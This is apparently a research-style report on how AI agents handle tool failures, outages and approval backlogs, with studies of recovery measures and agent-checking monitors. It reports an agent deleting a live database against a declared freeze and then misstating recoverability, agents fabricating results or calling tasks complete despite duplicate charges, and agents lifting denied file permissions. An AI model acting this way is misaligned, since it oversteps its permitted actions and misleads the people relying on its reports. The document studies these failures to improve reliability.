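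The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but so many sent confirmation requests at around the same time that a backlog formed and some replies came late. Waiting cars added to the congestion on streets where police were already directing traffic. Videos showed robotaxis at blocked intersections with their hazard lights blinking.

The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said the city had heard that Waymo cars were blocking some emergency vehicles, so he called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Tow truck operators said they had spent hours towing Waymo cars. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

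The blackout works as a natural experiment in overload, because the number of dark traffic signals jumped while the cars and their rules for requesting confirmation stayed the same. But Waymo didn't publish how many requests the cars made, how many people answered them or how long the cars waited. The 7,000 crossings include those that needed no confirmation, so that total doesn't measure the load.

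It is also unclear whether the approvers were only overloaded or partly unreachable. The power failure knocked out some cellular networks, and before Waymo gave its explanation, experts told Axios they suspected the cars had lost contact with the remote team. In its explanation, Waymo mentioned the backlog but didn't say whether connections also failed.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests two other possibilities. The cars may have rejected everything the remote team recommended, or the company may have had a poor system for ranking and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. Smith has seen the second problem elsewhere in the industry and warns that it can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the team may have needed to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats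 every car as independent. If the team answered requests in order of arrival, it could tell a car to proceed while the car in front was still waiting for a reply.

Smith also argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, has not reached an adequate minimal risk condition, so its automation would arguably be Level 3 instead of Level 4.

Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces the number of confirmation requests without adding staff. It differs from approving requests after a time limit because Waymo decides beforehand that a known outage justifies crossing without confirmation. The company also promised to revise its emergency plans and update its training for first responders.

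Information about power outages helps cars handle dark traffic signals but not most other emergencies. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, called the blackout a preview of what would happen in an earthquake, when cars might also face debris and closed roads. He recommended mock disaster drills with city officials. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said that a power failure in California is "not an edge case". Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants.

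### How quickly a queue grows

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly approvals can fall behind. Let λ be the number of requests that arrive each hour and μ the number that reviewers can clear. If the queue starts empty, reviewers take requests in order of arrival, and λ is larger than μ, then a request that arrives t hours into the surge waits

W(t) = (λ/μ − 1) · t

Ten reviewers who need two minutes per request can clear 300 an hour. If 600 arrive each hour, 300 are waiting after the first hour, and a request that arrives at that point waits another hour. Even if arrivals then fall to 200 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 100 an hour and takes three hours to clear.

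One fault can increase the number of approval requests and also make them harder to answer. In San Francisco, a power failure darkened traffic signals, which led to more requests, and it may also have cut some of the connections needed to answer them. At the shop, if the order lookup fails, the refund agent can't check delivery dates and could send every refund to a manager. The manager uses the same order system, so each request would also take longer to check.

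The next table continues the example and shows what happens if the fault also makes half of the ten reviewers unreachable.

| Situation | Requests per hour | Cleared per hour | Wait for a request arriving after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 200 | 300 | Little or none |
| Half the reviewers unreachable | 200 | 150 | 20 minutes |
| Requests triple | 600 | 300 | 1 hour |
| Both | 600 | 150 | 3 hours |

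A surge and a staff shortage together cause a three-hour wait, more than twice the 80 minutes expected from adding their separate effects. A developer who tests them on different days would therefore underestimate the risk.

A time limit can make an overload worse if the harness leaves expired requests in the queue. Suppose ten reviewers receive 600 requests an hour, and the harness denies any request that has waited ten minutes. Every request that arrives more than ten minutes into the surge expires before a reviewer reaches it. The reviewers stay busy, but their answers no longer have an effect. If the harness removes expired requests from the queue, the reviewers can answer about half of the new ones in time. Agents that automatically ask again after each denial would add to the load.

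### Measuring whether approvals are real checks

Reviewers could also shorten the queue by approving requests without reading them properly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents encourage this because people who approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. They also lose track of what the system is doing because they no longer do the work themselves. A manager who has approved routine refunds for months may be badly prepared for fifty unusual ones during an outage.

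Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that deliberately slow people down at important decisions, along with staff rotation and training to recognise fatigue. But slowing people down reduces capacity. If each check takes four minutes instead of two, the ten reviewers in the example clear only 150 requests an hour. A developer who wants careful approvals needs more reviewers or an agent that sends fewer requests.

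Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft about AI agents at financial institutions, propose several ways to measure whether approvals are genuine:

- how long people take to approve
- how often they edit or reject a proposal
- whether the request names the specific resource that the action would affect
- how many deliberately wrong but harmless proposals they catch

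If the logs show that people approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as one that handles the whole task itself and asks for help when it is uncertain, even if its software requires a person to approve every important action. They write that the risk with such agents lies in the handoff.

The planted proposals are probably the most informative measure, since a quick approval could come from an expert or from someone who isn't reading. But reviewers who catch nine out of ten when work is slow may catch far fewer during a surge, so the shop should plant some at busy times too.

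Approval times can also mislead because they leave out requests that nobody approves. In the example with a ten-minute limit, every approved request has waited less than ten minutes, even though half of all requests expire. The shop should also record how many requests expire without an answer. If it rechecks each action after approval, it should record how often the recheck blocks an action that a manager has approved.

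## Fault reports and incidents from deployed systems

In a fault-injection experiment, the researcher decides how often a tool breaks and for how long. To learn what faults a refund agent will face in daily use, a developer needs records from deployed systems, such as public bug reports, companies' error logs and accounts of incidents.

### What public bug reports contain

Iannillo and colleagues took the fault mix for their experiment from GitHub. In September 2025, they collected 1,774 active public repositories of MCP servers from two directories, with up to 200 recent bug reports, requests and proposed code changes from each repository. They joined related items into threads and removed duplicates, build problems and non-English threads, which left 57,240 threads.

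GPT-4o then classified each thread by the kind of failure it described, if any, and how long the fault lasted. About three-quarters of the threads described no failure. Another 13,824 had a clear failure type and duration, and these determined the mix of faults.

| What the agent would get | Threads | Share of threads | Permanent within this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 9,841 | 71.2% | 92% |
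| Wrong output in a valid format | 1,889 | 13.7% | 92% |
| No answer | 1,134 | 8.2% | 85% |
| Output of the wrong type | 559 | 4.0% | 91% |
| A late answer | 209 | 1.5% | 75% |
| Output with a small mistake | 192 | 1.4% | 92% |

Permanent faults made up 91.3% of the total, intermittent faults 8.0% and transient faults 0.75%. In 19.1% of the faults, the result looked successful but its content was wrong, and in 9.7% the answer was missing or late. The 19.1% includes output of the wrong type, which a client can catch by checking the output schema. Without these type errors, silent faults make up about 15% of the total.

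To check the labels, two researchers independently classified a sample of 117 threads. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for failure type and 0.80 for persistence (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This agreement between two people shows that the categories are clear enough to apply, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o applied them correctly.

Two smaller studies suggest that the larger study's collection may contain many bugs that an agent calling a tool would never meet. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) started from the same 1,774 repositories and shares some authors with the larger study. In a trial sample of 100 items that had passed its filter for bugs, 80 were ordinary programming problems unrelated to MCP. The team filtered again, read 2,016 threads by hand and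 confirmed 833 faults. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), a separate study, found that only 407 of 3,282 bug reports concerned MCP.

The hand-read threads include examples of silent failure. One server searched a user's notes and returned an empty result for any address containing an underscore, even when matching notes existed. Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed 55 developers, and 67% had encountered faults in how a server returns a tool's result, a category that includes reporting success after a failure. That percentage is rough because fewer than one in twenty of the invited developers replied.

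### Why bug reports overstate lasting faults

Nobody at a shop is likely to file a bug report when the order lookup fails once and works on the next try. If it fails every time for every customer, someone will report it within hours, and the maintainer will be able to reproduce it.

Let m be the number of reports of a type of fault, r the chance that such a fault gets reported, and n the number of faults that actually occurred. For transient (T) and permanent (P) faults,

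n_T / n_P = (m_T / m_P) · (r_P / r_T)

The collection contains 12,616 permanent faults and 104 transient ones, a ratio of 121 to 1. If a permanent fault is 1,000 times as likely to be reported as a transient one, transient faults are actually about eight times as common, but if it is only 50 times as likely, permanent faults are still more common. Nobody has measured this difference in reporting for MCP servers, so we can't tell from the reports which kind is more common.

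The reports are also counted by thread rather than by failed call, so a bug that broke a million calls can count the same as one that broke ten. For these reasons, Iannillo and colleagues call their mix a "stress profile" and say it doesn't give failure rates. They note that its shape resembles the record of 18 NASA missions, in which 61.4% of 520 software faults were of a kind engineers can reliably reproduce. That record gives some support to the idea that permanent faults are common, although 61% is far below 91%.

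Silent faults are probably under-reported, because someone has to notice them first.

MCP servers also handle only some of the tool calls that agents make. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, 1.4% of nearly two million tool calls went to MCP tools that users had installed.

### Error rates in production

Some of the broadest production data comes from the monitoring company Datadog, whose *State of AI Engineering* covers calls to language models by more than a thousand of its customers. In February 2026, 5% of calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors were rate limits. In March, 2% of calls returned an error, and almost a third of those errors were rate limits. Rate-limit errors therefore fell from 3% of all calls to roughly 0.6%, while other errors fell from 2% to about 1.4%.

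A small error rate per call can affect many tasks. If errors were independent, an agent making 20 model calls per task would encounter at least one error in 33% of tasks at the March rate (1 − 0.98²⁰) and in 64% at the February rate. But rate-limit errors come in bursts, so they probably affect fewer tasks, but each of those several times. Datadog warns that agents' retries can add to the load and turn a short burst into a lasting failure.

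These figures cover only the model service. Error rates for tools are harder to find. Pipeworx's *How we cut our MCP gateway's error rate from 28% to 7%* reports that 27.6% of 1,579 tool calls failed in one week at a small company that connects agents to 295 live data sources. The causes included rate limits at those sources and agents choosing the wrong one of several similar tools. The rate later fell to 7%, which suggests that the company could fix most of the causes, but one week of data from one company is weak evidence about error rates elsewhere.

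In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, the tool error rate was 11.0% for terminal commands, 5.2% for searches of US company filings and 0.3% for file operations. It also varied by model, from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that many "tool errors" are the model's own mistakes, such as a badly written command. The agents recovered from most of these errors within the same run.

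Studies differ on whether such errors make agents fail. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, a business software platform, and found similar error rates in the tasks it completed and the tasks it failed. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that most models succeeded less often when they had more tool errors. Its error count includes calls to tools that don't exist, which are a sign that the model is confused about the task. A brief error from a working service may do less harm than one caused by the model's misunderstanding.

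*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks using 36 real MCP servers, with their actual rate limits and temporary errors. An automated diagnosis of about 6,900 failed attempts attributed 36.7% to tool calls. Most of those were the model's own mistakes, such as picking the wrong tool or calling none. Failure to recover from an error accounted for 10.3% of all failures. That figure leaves out every error the agent overcame, so it doesn't measure how often errors occurred. It may also leave out silent faults, because a wrong answer based on wrong data can look like bad reasoning.

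Companies that run agents have better records than they publish. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, calculates a normal error rate for each tool and each model and alerts its engineers when errors rise well above it. According to a summary by ZenML, the company separates errors caused by an outside provider's outage from those caused by the model's invalid requests. Published figures rarely separate the two, although a developer needs that distinction to decide whether to change the agent or find a more reliable tool.

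Some operators may not know their own error rate. MCP reports a failed tool call as an ordinary result with an error flag. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, warns that a dashboard tracking only protocol errors will count every such failure as a success. A lookup that returns outdated data, such as yesterday's orders, doesn't set the flag, so it won't appear in any error log.

### Servers that disappear

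*MCPEvol-Bench* includes weekly checks of 1,869 remotely hosted MCP servers. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The decline was faster in *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study in which 193 of 464 servers were unreachable about three days after the researchers confirmed them.

Many of these servers were probably experiments that their owners abandoned, and a shop would presumably choose its suppliers more carefully. The samples also differ too much for the figures to be combined. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) warns against comparing its results directly with those of an earlier study for this reason. Still, a developer who picks a server from a public directory has to plan for it possibly disappearing within months.

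Even working servers may fail together. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 servers and reached 76, of which 65 were on the network of one company, Cloudflare. If s_i is the share of servers on network i, the chance that two servers picked at random are on the same network is

Σ s_i² ≈ 0.74

The sample exaggerates this somewhat. Most of it came from one directory, Smithery, whose servers all share a single web domain.

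### When dependencies fail together

A developer might protect the refund agent by letting it get delivery dates from either the order system or the courier. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. Reliability engineers describe shared causes with a factor β, the share of each system's downtime that comes from a cause affecting both. With p as the chance that either one is down,

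P(both down) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the primary and the backup are both down about 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often as they would be if they failed independently, so the backup is much less useful than it looks.

The Amazon cloud outage of 20 October 2025 shows how far one fault can spread. According to Amazon, the outage began in a system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and left DynamoDB's address record empty, so other programs could no longer find the database, although it was intact.

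Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other Amazon services that relied on DynamoDB had fallen behind. The system that starts new virtual servers had such a backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them, much like approval requests in an overloaded queue. Full recovery took about 14 hours, until the following afternoon. Meanwhile, the single permanent fault caused intermittent faults elsewhere, as some automatic health checks alternately failed and passed, moving working equipment in and out of service.

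An error check also missed a failure during the outage. Amazon had designed its customer support site to bypass a system holding account data if requests to that system failed. The system returned invalid answers instead, so the site kept using it and locked out legitimate customers who needed help with the outage.

Many websites and apps went down, including the AI search service Perplexity. Amazon's account describes its own systems in detail but doesn't cover what customers' agents did while their tools were failing. That would have been useful evidence on how agents handle losing several dependencies at once.

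### A model service that got worse without going down

Three bugs lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models between August and early September 2025, as the company described in a public account that September. One bug initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context length. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The other two bugs could make Claude choose wrong words, occasionally including Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.

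The requests still got answers, so a monitor that counted errors would have shown a healthy service. Anthropic's own tests also missed the problem at first, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users' experiences varied because each bug affected different models and servers at different rates. After one misrouted request, a user's later requests often went to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted.

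The company responsible wrote this account, but it named the bugs, gave dates and admitted that it was slow to find them. The account doesn't measure how many tasks went wrong as a result. There are broader data on model services. For example, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Providers' public status pages are less help with this kind of fault, because they mostly report whether a service is available.

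### A deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically.

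Lemkin published screenshots during the incident, and Masad's response confirms the deletion. The cause is less certain. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". An empty result is a plausible trigger, since agents handled empty results worst in *AgentCheck*. But a model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is newly generated text and may not describe what led to the deletion.

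The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and Replit's software didn't enforce it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of 30 public incidents with coding agents, distinguishes limits that people stated from limits that code enforced. Some of the people involved couldn't tell which kind they had, even though most were experienced developers. The study doesn't establish how often this happens.

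### How the field compares with the experiments

The experiments leave out an important range of fault durations. In ToolMaze, a transient fault affects one call. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, permanent faults made up 99.5% of those that took effect, a higher share than in the bug reports. This is because a permanent fault hit every later call, while intermittent faults rarely took effect. The Amazon outage lasted hours, which is effectively permanent for a customer waiting in a chat, but an overnight job could run again the next day. Most of the errors Datadog recorded in February were rate limits, which usually clear with time and rarely appear in the bug reports.

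The experiments provide better evidence about silent failures than field records do. Researchers who corrupt a result know it is wrong and can count how often an agent accepts it. Field records contain only the silent faults that somebody eventually noticed, which took weeks in Anthropic's case. Developers therefore can't use the 19.1% in the bug reports to estimate how often a tool's answer is wrong.

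The experiments are weakest at testing faults that occur together, because they typically break the tools or the model service and leave the agent's other dependencies working. In the Amazon outage, and perhaps in the San Francisco blackout, one cause affected several dependencies. A shop whose order system, courier lookup and approval messages all ran in Amazon's Virginia region could have lost all three on the same night, even if its agent had passed a separate test for the loss of each.

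## Trials of measures that help agents recover

When a tool call fails, the refund agent can repeat it, change it, or stop and tell the customer. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by which of these responses is correct.

| Kind of error | Example for the refund agent | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The order lookup returns a 503 | Repeat the same call |
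| Fixable | The refund tool rejects an empty "reason" field | Fill in the field and call again |
| Unrecoverable | The order system denies the agent access | Stop and report the problem |
| Ambiguous | The lookup returns "order not found" | Depends on the context |

Models often choose the wrong response to a tool error. When Woo and colleagues left a transient error message where the tool had returned it, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends limiting retries and then turning to a fallback or a human, because too many retries can add to an overload.

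Whether an agent can recover from an error can depend on what it is allowed to do. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped their agents from changing a file's access settings. When they lifted that block, DeepSeek-V4 gave the correct answer in 81.9% of the runs with a denied file, up from 9.7%. The researchers count this as recovery, but an organization that had denied access on purpose would consider it a breach.

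### A payment that times out

Suppose the shop's agent can also take payments, and it charges a customer $40 for a replacement kettle, but the call times out. As with refunds, the agent can't tell from the timeout whether the payment went through, so if it retries without checking, it could charge the customer twice.

A careful agent checks the list of recent charges before it retries a payment. This prevents a double charge if the original charge is already on the list, but not if it is still waiting in the payment company's queue.

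| Time | Event | Total charged without a key | Total charged with a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent sends the charge | $0 | $0 |
| 10:00:30 | The call times out | $0 | $0 |
| 10:00:40 | The agent finds no charge on the list | $0 | $0 |
| 10:00:45 | The agent sends the charge again, and it goes through | $40 | $40 |
| 10:01:30 | The original request leaves the queue | $80 | $40 |

The key in the last column is an idempotency key, a unique value that the client attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. The payment company Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result for every repeat, according to its *Idempotent requests*. *API idempotency*, from the payment company Adyen, says that a client can resend a timed-out payment several times and the customer will pay only once.

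Stripe also saves errors, so if the first request ended in a 500 error, a retry with the same key gets the same error. This is safe but doesn't help the caller recover. Retrying with a new key brings back the risk of a double charge.

The harness can create the key so that the model doesn't have to remember it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. If blocks last an hour, a call at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 wrongly get different keys, while two genuine orders for the same kettle at 10:10 and 10:20 might get the same one.

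*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing, email and ticketing, in 25,930 runs. A log recorded every action that took effect, so a double charge counted even if the agent later refunded it. When the six strongest models were told to do everything exactly once, actions still took effect more than once in 0.5% of runs where only the reply was lost, 56% where the original request was still on its way, and 74% where the network delivered one request twice. In the last case the agent sees no error, so only an idempotency key sent with the first attempt can help.

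Li also proves that checking first can't solve the problem of a delayed request by itself. Suppose the agent retries T seconds after the timeout, having found nothing, and the original takes effect δ seconds after the timeout. If δ > T, the action happens twice. The agent can't just refuse to retry, because everything it has seen would look the same if the original had been lost for good, and then the customer would never get her kettle. Waiting works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay Δ. The agent can then wait until

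Δ + λ

where λ is the time a completed action needs to show up in the records, and check after that.

When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes brought success to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour brought success only to 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes. Having a program attach keys to every action gave 94% success in a minute and a half.

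When every action accepted a key, agents attached one unprompted in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates across all the fault types in that comparison fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new key for the retry, such as by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

The strongest models duplicated actions less often when they couldn't check the outcome (13%) than when they could (28% to 31%), because they usually asked a person when they couldn't check. When Li added automatic retries below the model, as many client libraries do by default, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

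The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so the shop would probably learn about a double charge from the customer, not the agent. These rates apply once a fault has occurred. A simulation can't measure how often real payment requests get stuck in a queue.

### Circuit breakers and fallback chains

During a long outage, even safe retries waste time and add load to a failing service. A circuit breaker is a program that sits between the harness and a tool and blocks calls when the tool keeps failing. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes its three states. The names come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means calls get through.

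- **Closed:** Calls go to the tool as usual, and the breaker counts recent failures. Too many within a set period open it.
- **Open:** Every call fails immediately without reaching the tool. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** A few trial calls go through. If enough of them succeed in a row, the breaker closes. If any fails, it opens again.

AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends such a cutoff for every external dependency. Its example settings open the breaker when half of the calls in a 60-second window fail or when five in a row time out, and try the tool again after 30 seconds. Suppose the shop's agents call the order lookup 40 times a minute and the lookup goes down for ten minutes. They would make 400 useless calls without a breaker, but only about 25 with these settings and one trial call at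 a time.

The same guidance recommends separate retry rules for each tool and a fallback chain for important ones. The refund agent, for example, might try the order system first, then the courier's records, then record the details of claims without paying them, and finally hand over to an employee. AWS suggests storing the chain's order in a shared tool registry so that developers don't have to update every agent when a tool changes. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* adds that each fallback should notify users when quality drops.

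This last point matters more for agents than for ordinary software. Microsoft mentions that an open circuit breaker can return a default or stored value instead of an error. A web shop might then show yesterday's prices with a warning on the page. If an agent's harness passes yesterday's order record to the model without a warning, it hides the failure from the model.

Half-open trials also need care when the tool's calls have real effects, since a trial payment moves real money. Microsoft suggests using a special health-check call instead, if the service offers one. Requiring several successes in a row also avoids the problem with the solar telescope's system, which returned to full operation after a single successful call.

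Circuit breakers are well established in ordinary software, but AWS gives its thresholds as examples and reports no trial of them with agents. A breaker also counts only the failures it detects, so it stays closed and lets calls continue when a lookup returns the wrong customer's order.

### Changing how the model receives an error

A harness normally leaves an error inside the tool's result. Woo and colleagues tested whether the same information works better elsewhere in the conversation. They ran 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on software that always gives the same output for the same input, so random variation between runs couldn't affect the comparison.

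They wrote one sentence of guidance for each kind of error. For transient errors, for example, it says that retrying the same call should succeed. They then compared several ways of delivering it, including these:

- The guidance follows the error inside the tool's result.
- A note with the error and the guidance goes into a user message, and the failed call disappears from the history.
- The same note opens a new user turn after the failed call, which stays in the history.

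Removing the failed call made two Llama models much less likely to stop after an unrecoverable error. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message and no guidance, in 2% with the failed call removed and the note in its place, and in 100% with the failed call kept and the note in a new turn. Across the other models, the two ways of delivering the note worked about equally well in the synthetic tests, so the best one depends on the model.

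The researchers built the new-turn version into the software that runs the model and tested it on two benchmarks. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, it raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from transient faults, where Qwen3-8B went from 3% to 43%. The baseline was the ordinary error message, which has no guidance, so these gains don't show how much the note's position contributes.

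The software had to infer each error's type from its wording. It gave the correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. A version that was given the type of every fault did another 17 to 19 points better, even though it left its guidance in the tool's result. This suggests that clearly labelling tool errors would help more than moving the message.

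On the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the change had no measurable effect (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones). The software treated a missing tool as ambiguous and gave no guidance for it. The benchmark also scores the final state of a long task, and one better step may not change that state. Kraishan had found that timeouts barely lowered this score, so there may have been little to recover.

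In a small test, a coding agent that lacked access to some data reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new delivery and in 7 of 12 runs without it. In 5 of the runs without it, the agent wrote a file of made-up results.

Guidance to retry is dangerous for payments, because an error message doesn't show whether a call is safe to repeat. Woo and colleagues therefore say such guidance should apply only to tools that read data or are protected against duplicates.

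### Matching the repair to the failure

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) extends the list of errors and repairs. Its orchestrator, a control program around the agent, classifies each failure and picks a repair within a fixed budget. It searches again when information is outdated, consults another source when sources conflict, and breaks the loop when the agent keeps repeating itself. It then checks the result.

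One recovery system completed 98.8% of runs on 100 artificial tasks, compared with 94.5% for a system that only retried and 93.8% for one that made a whole new plan after each failure. The difference was largest when the systems had few attempts.

| Recovery attempts allowed | Only retries | New plan each time | Matched repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 94.3% | 97.8% |
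| 5 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

Plain retrying nearly caught up when it was allowed five attempts. That can happen only if most faults, unlike an expired access key, go away when the system tries again.

The main experiment used programmed steps instead of a language model. In a follow-up with a live model and 15 tasks, all three systems completed every run, so that test couldn't show any advantage. In a separate experiment, tools returned wrong but plausible results without reporting an error. The checking step cut silent failures to zero, compared with 13% to 18% for systems without it. But the wrong results came from a fixed set of templates, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the step would handle the wrong data a shop might get.

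An earlier approach was to train the model to recover. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) injected failures into records of agents at work and had GPT-5 add the correct recovery steps. They then trained four open models on more than 50,000 of these examples. When an error occurred in use, the system also looked up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applied the repair listed for it.

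One of the models, Gemma-3-12B, recovered from 89.7% of failures, compared with 32.8% for an agent trained only on successful runs. Without the stored repairs, its recovery rate fell to 61.4%. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the test may have favoured the style of recovery it had taught. The models are now old, and the trial used no live tools.

### Checking answers and results

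Kaynar and colleagues tried a different remedy for the fabrications they had measured. A second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches the agent. Once an error has appeared, this Monitor reviews each step and can send advice, such as to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its answer, the Monitor runs up to four checks:

1. **Grounding.** A program looks for the answer's main values in the tools' outputs and objects if none of them is there.
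2. **Surfacing.** If the answer states no value that a program can check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. **Recomputing.** For a sum, average or count, a program repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before a failed grounding check can block the answer, since a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
4. **Drift.** For the remaining answers, the model judges whether the agent answered a different question from the one it was asked.

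An objection doesn't block the answer for good. The agent gets the reason and can revise once.

The Monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama agents gained most, with the smaller one going from 19% to 39% correct. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The Monitor made 6.4 model calls per run on average, on top of the agent's own 11 steps. Nearly all of those calls were for reviewing steps. The study doesn't separate the effect of the advice from that of the final checks.

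An early version asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. The model had no more access to the truth than the agent did, so it could judge only whether an answer looked suspicious, and a correct answer reached by an unusual route can also look suspicious. A program, however, can check whether "$48,750" appears in a tool's output.

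The Monitor helped least with partial results, where a wrong total still matches the rows the agent received. Fabrication after partial results fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The step-by-step review starts only after a visible error, and the Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial results.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that checks each tool's result as it arrives. The program learns rules from fault-free runs, for instance that a price is always positive or that an order's status is one of a few known words. If a result breaks a rule, the program adds a notice identifying the rule and listing other tools the agent could try, and the agent decides what to do.

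On difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the notices raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The list of other tools seems to have produced the gain. In a separate test, agents that got only a warning did no better than agents that got nothing, and adding the list to the warning raised completion by 11.4 percentage points.

The program's rules also limit what it can detect. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested it on eight more types of fault, taken from a published account of real incidents. It caught about 46% of these faults, and completion didn't improve. In a breakdown for one of the two models, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in ordinary-looking text. For the refund agent, it would flag a kettle priced at −$40 but probably not a delivery date wrong by a week.

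### Model, harness or tool

Li's experiment gives the best direct evidence on where to apply a remedy, at least for duplicated actions. When an agent could find out what had happened by checking, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates and the tool's rules, such as whether it accepts keys, for 30%. When checking couldn't settle it, the tool's rules accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. Three commercial harnesses and a minimal one behaved almost identically with the same models, so switching to another harness is unlikely to fix the problem. The harness still matters, because automatic retries did so much damage.

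| Measure | Where it sits | What it helps with | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for recovery | Model | Familiar explicit errors | Wrong data without an error, delayed requests |
| Guidance added to errors | Harness or model service | Errors whose wording it recognises | Unfamiliar errors, all silent faults |
| Circuit breaker | Harness | Long outages and overload | Wrong data, the fate of a payment that timed out |
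| Monitor | Harness | Answers that the tools' outputs don't support | Answers based on incomplete outputs |
| Learned rules for results | Harness | Impossible or unusual values | Wrong values that look normal |
| Idempotency key | Tool, with the harness or model sending it | Duplicate actions | A wrong amount, which the customer pays once |

Developers who combine these measures have to check how the measures interact. In Li's experiment, a program in the harness told the model that it would verify any repeated action. GPT-6 Sol then asked a person for help less often and relied on a check that couldn't detect delayed requests. Its duplication rate for those requests rose from 50% to 71%.

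None of these measures reliably catches outdated or incomplete data when every value looks normal. The tool can best expose these faults, because it can report how old its data is and how many rows a search found. The harness could then stop the agent from using day-old orders, or warn it that it has only 500 of 1,000 rows, but none of these trials tested this approach.

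## Should an agent's limits define degraded modes?

The refund agent's order lookup will sometimes be down, even with careful retries and idempotency keys. The developer has to decide beforehand what the agent may do during an outage, and can write that decision into the agent's operating envelope in three broad ways.

### Three designs

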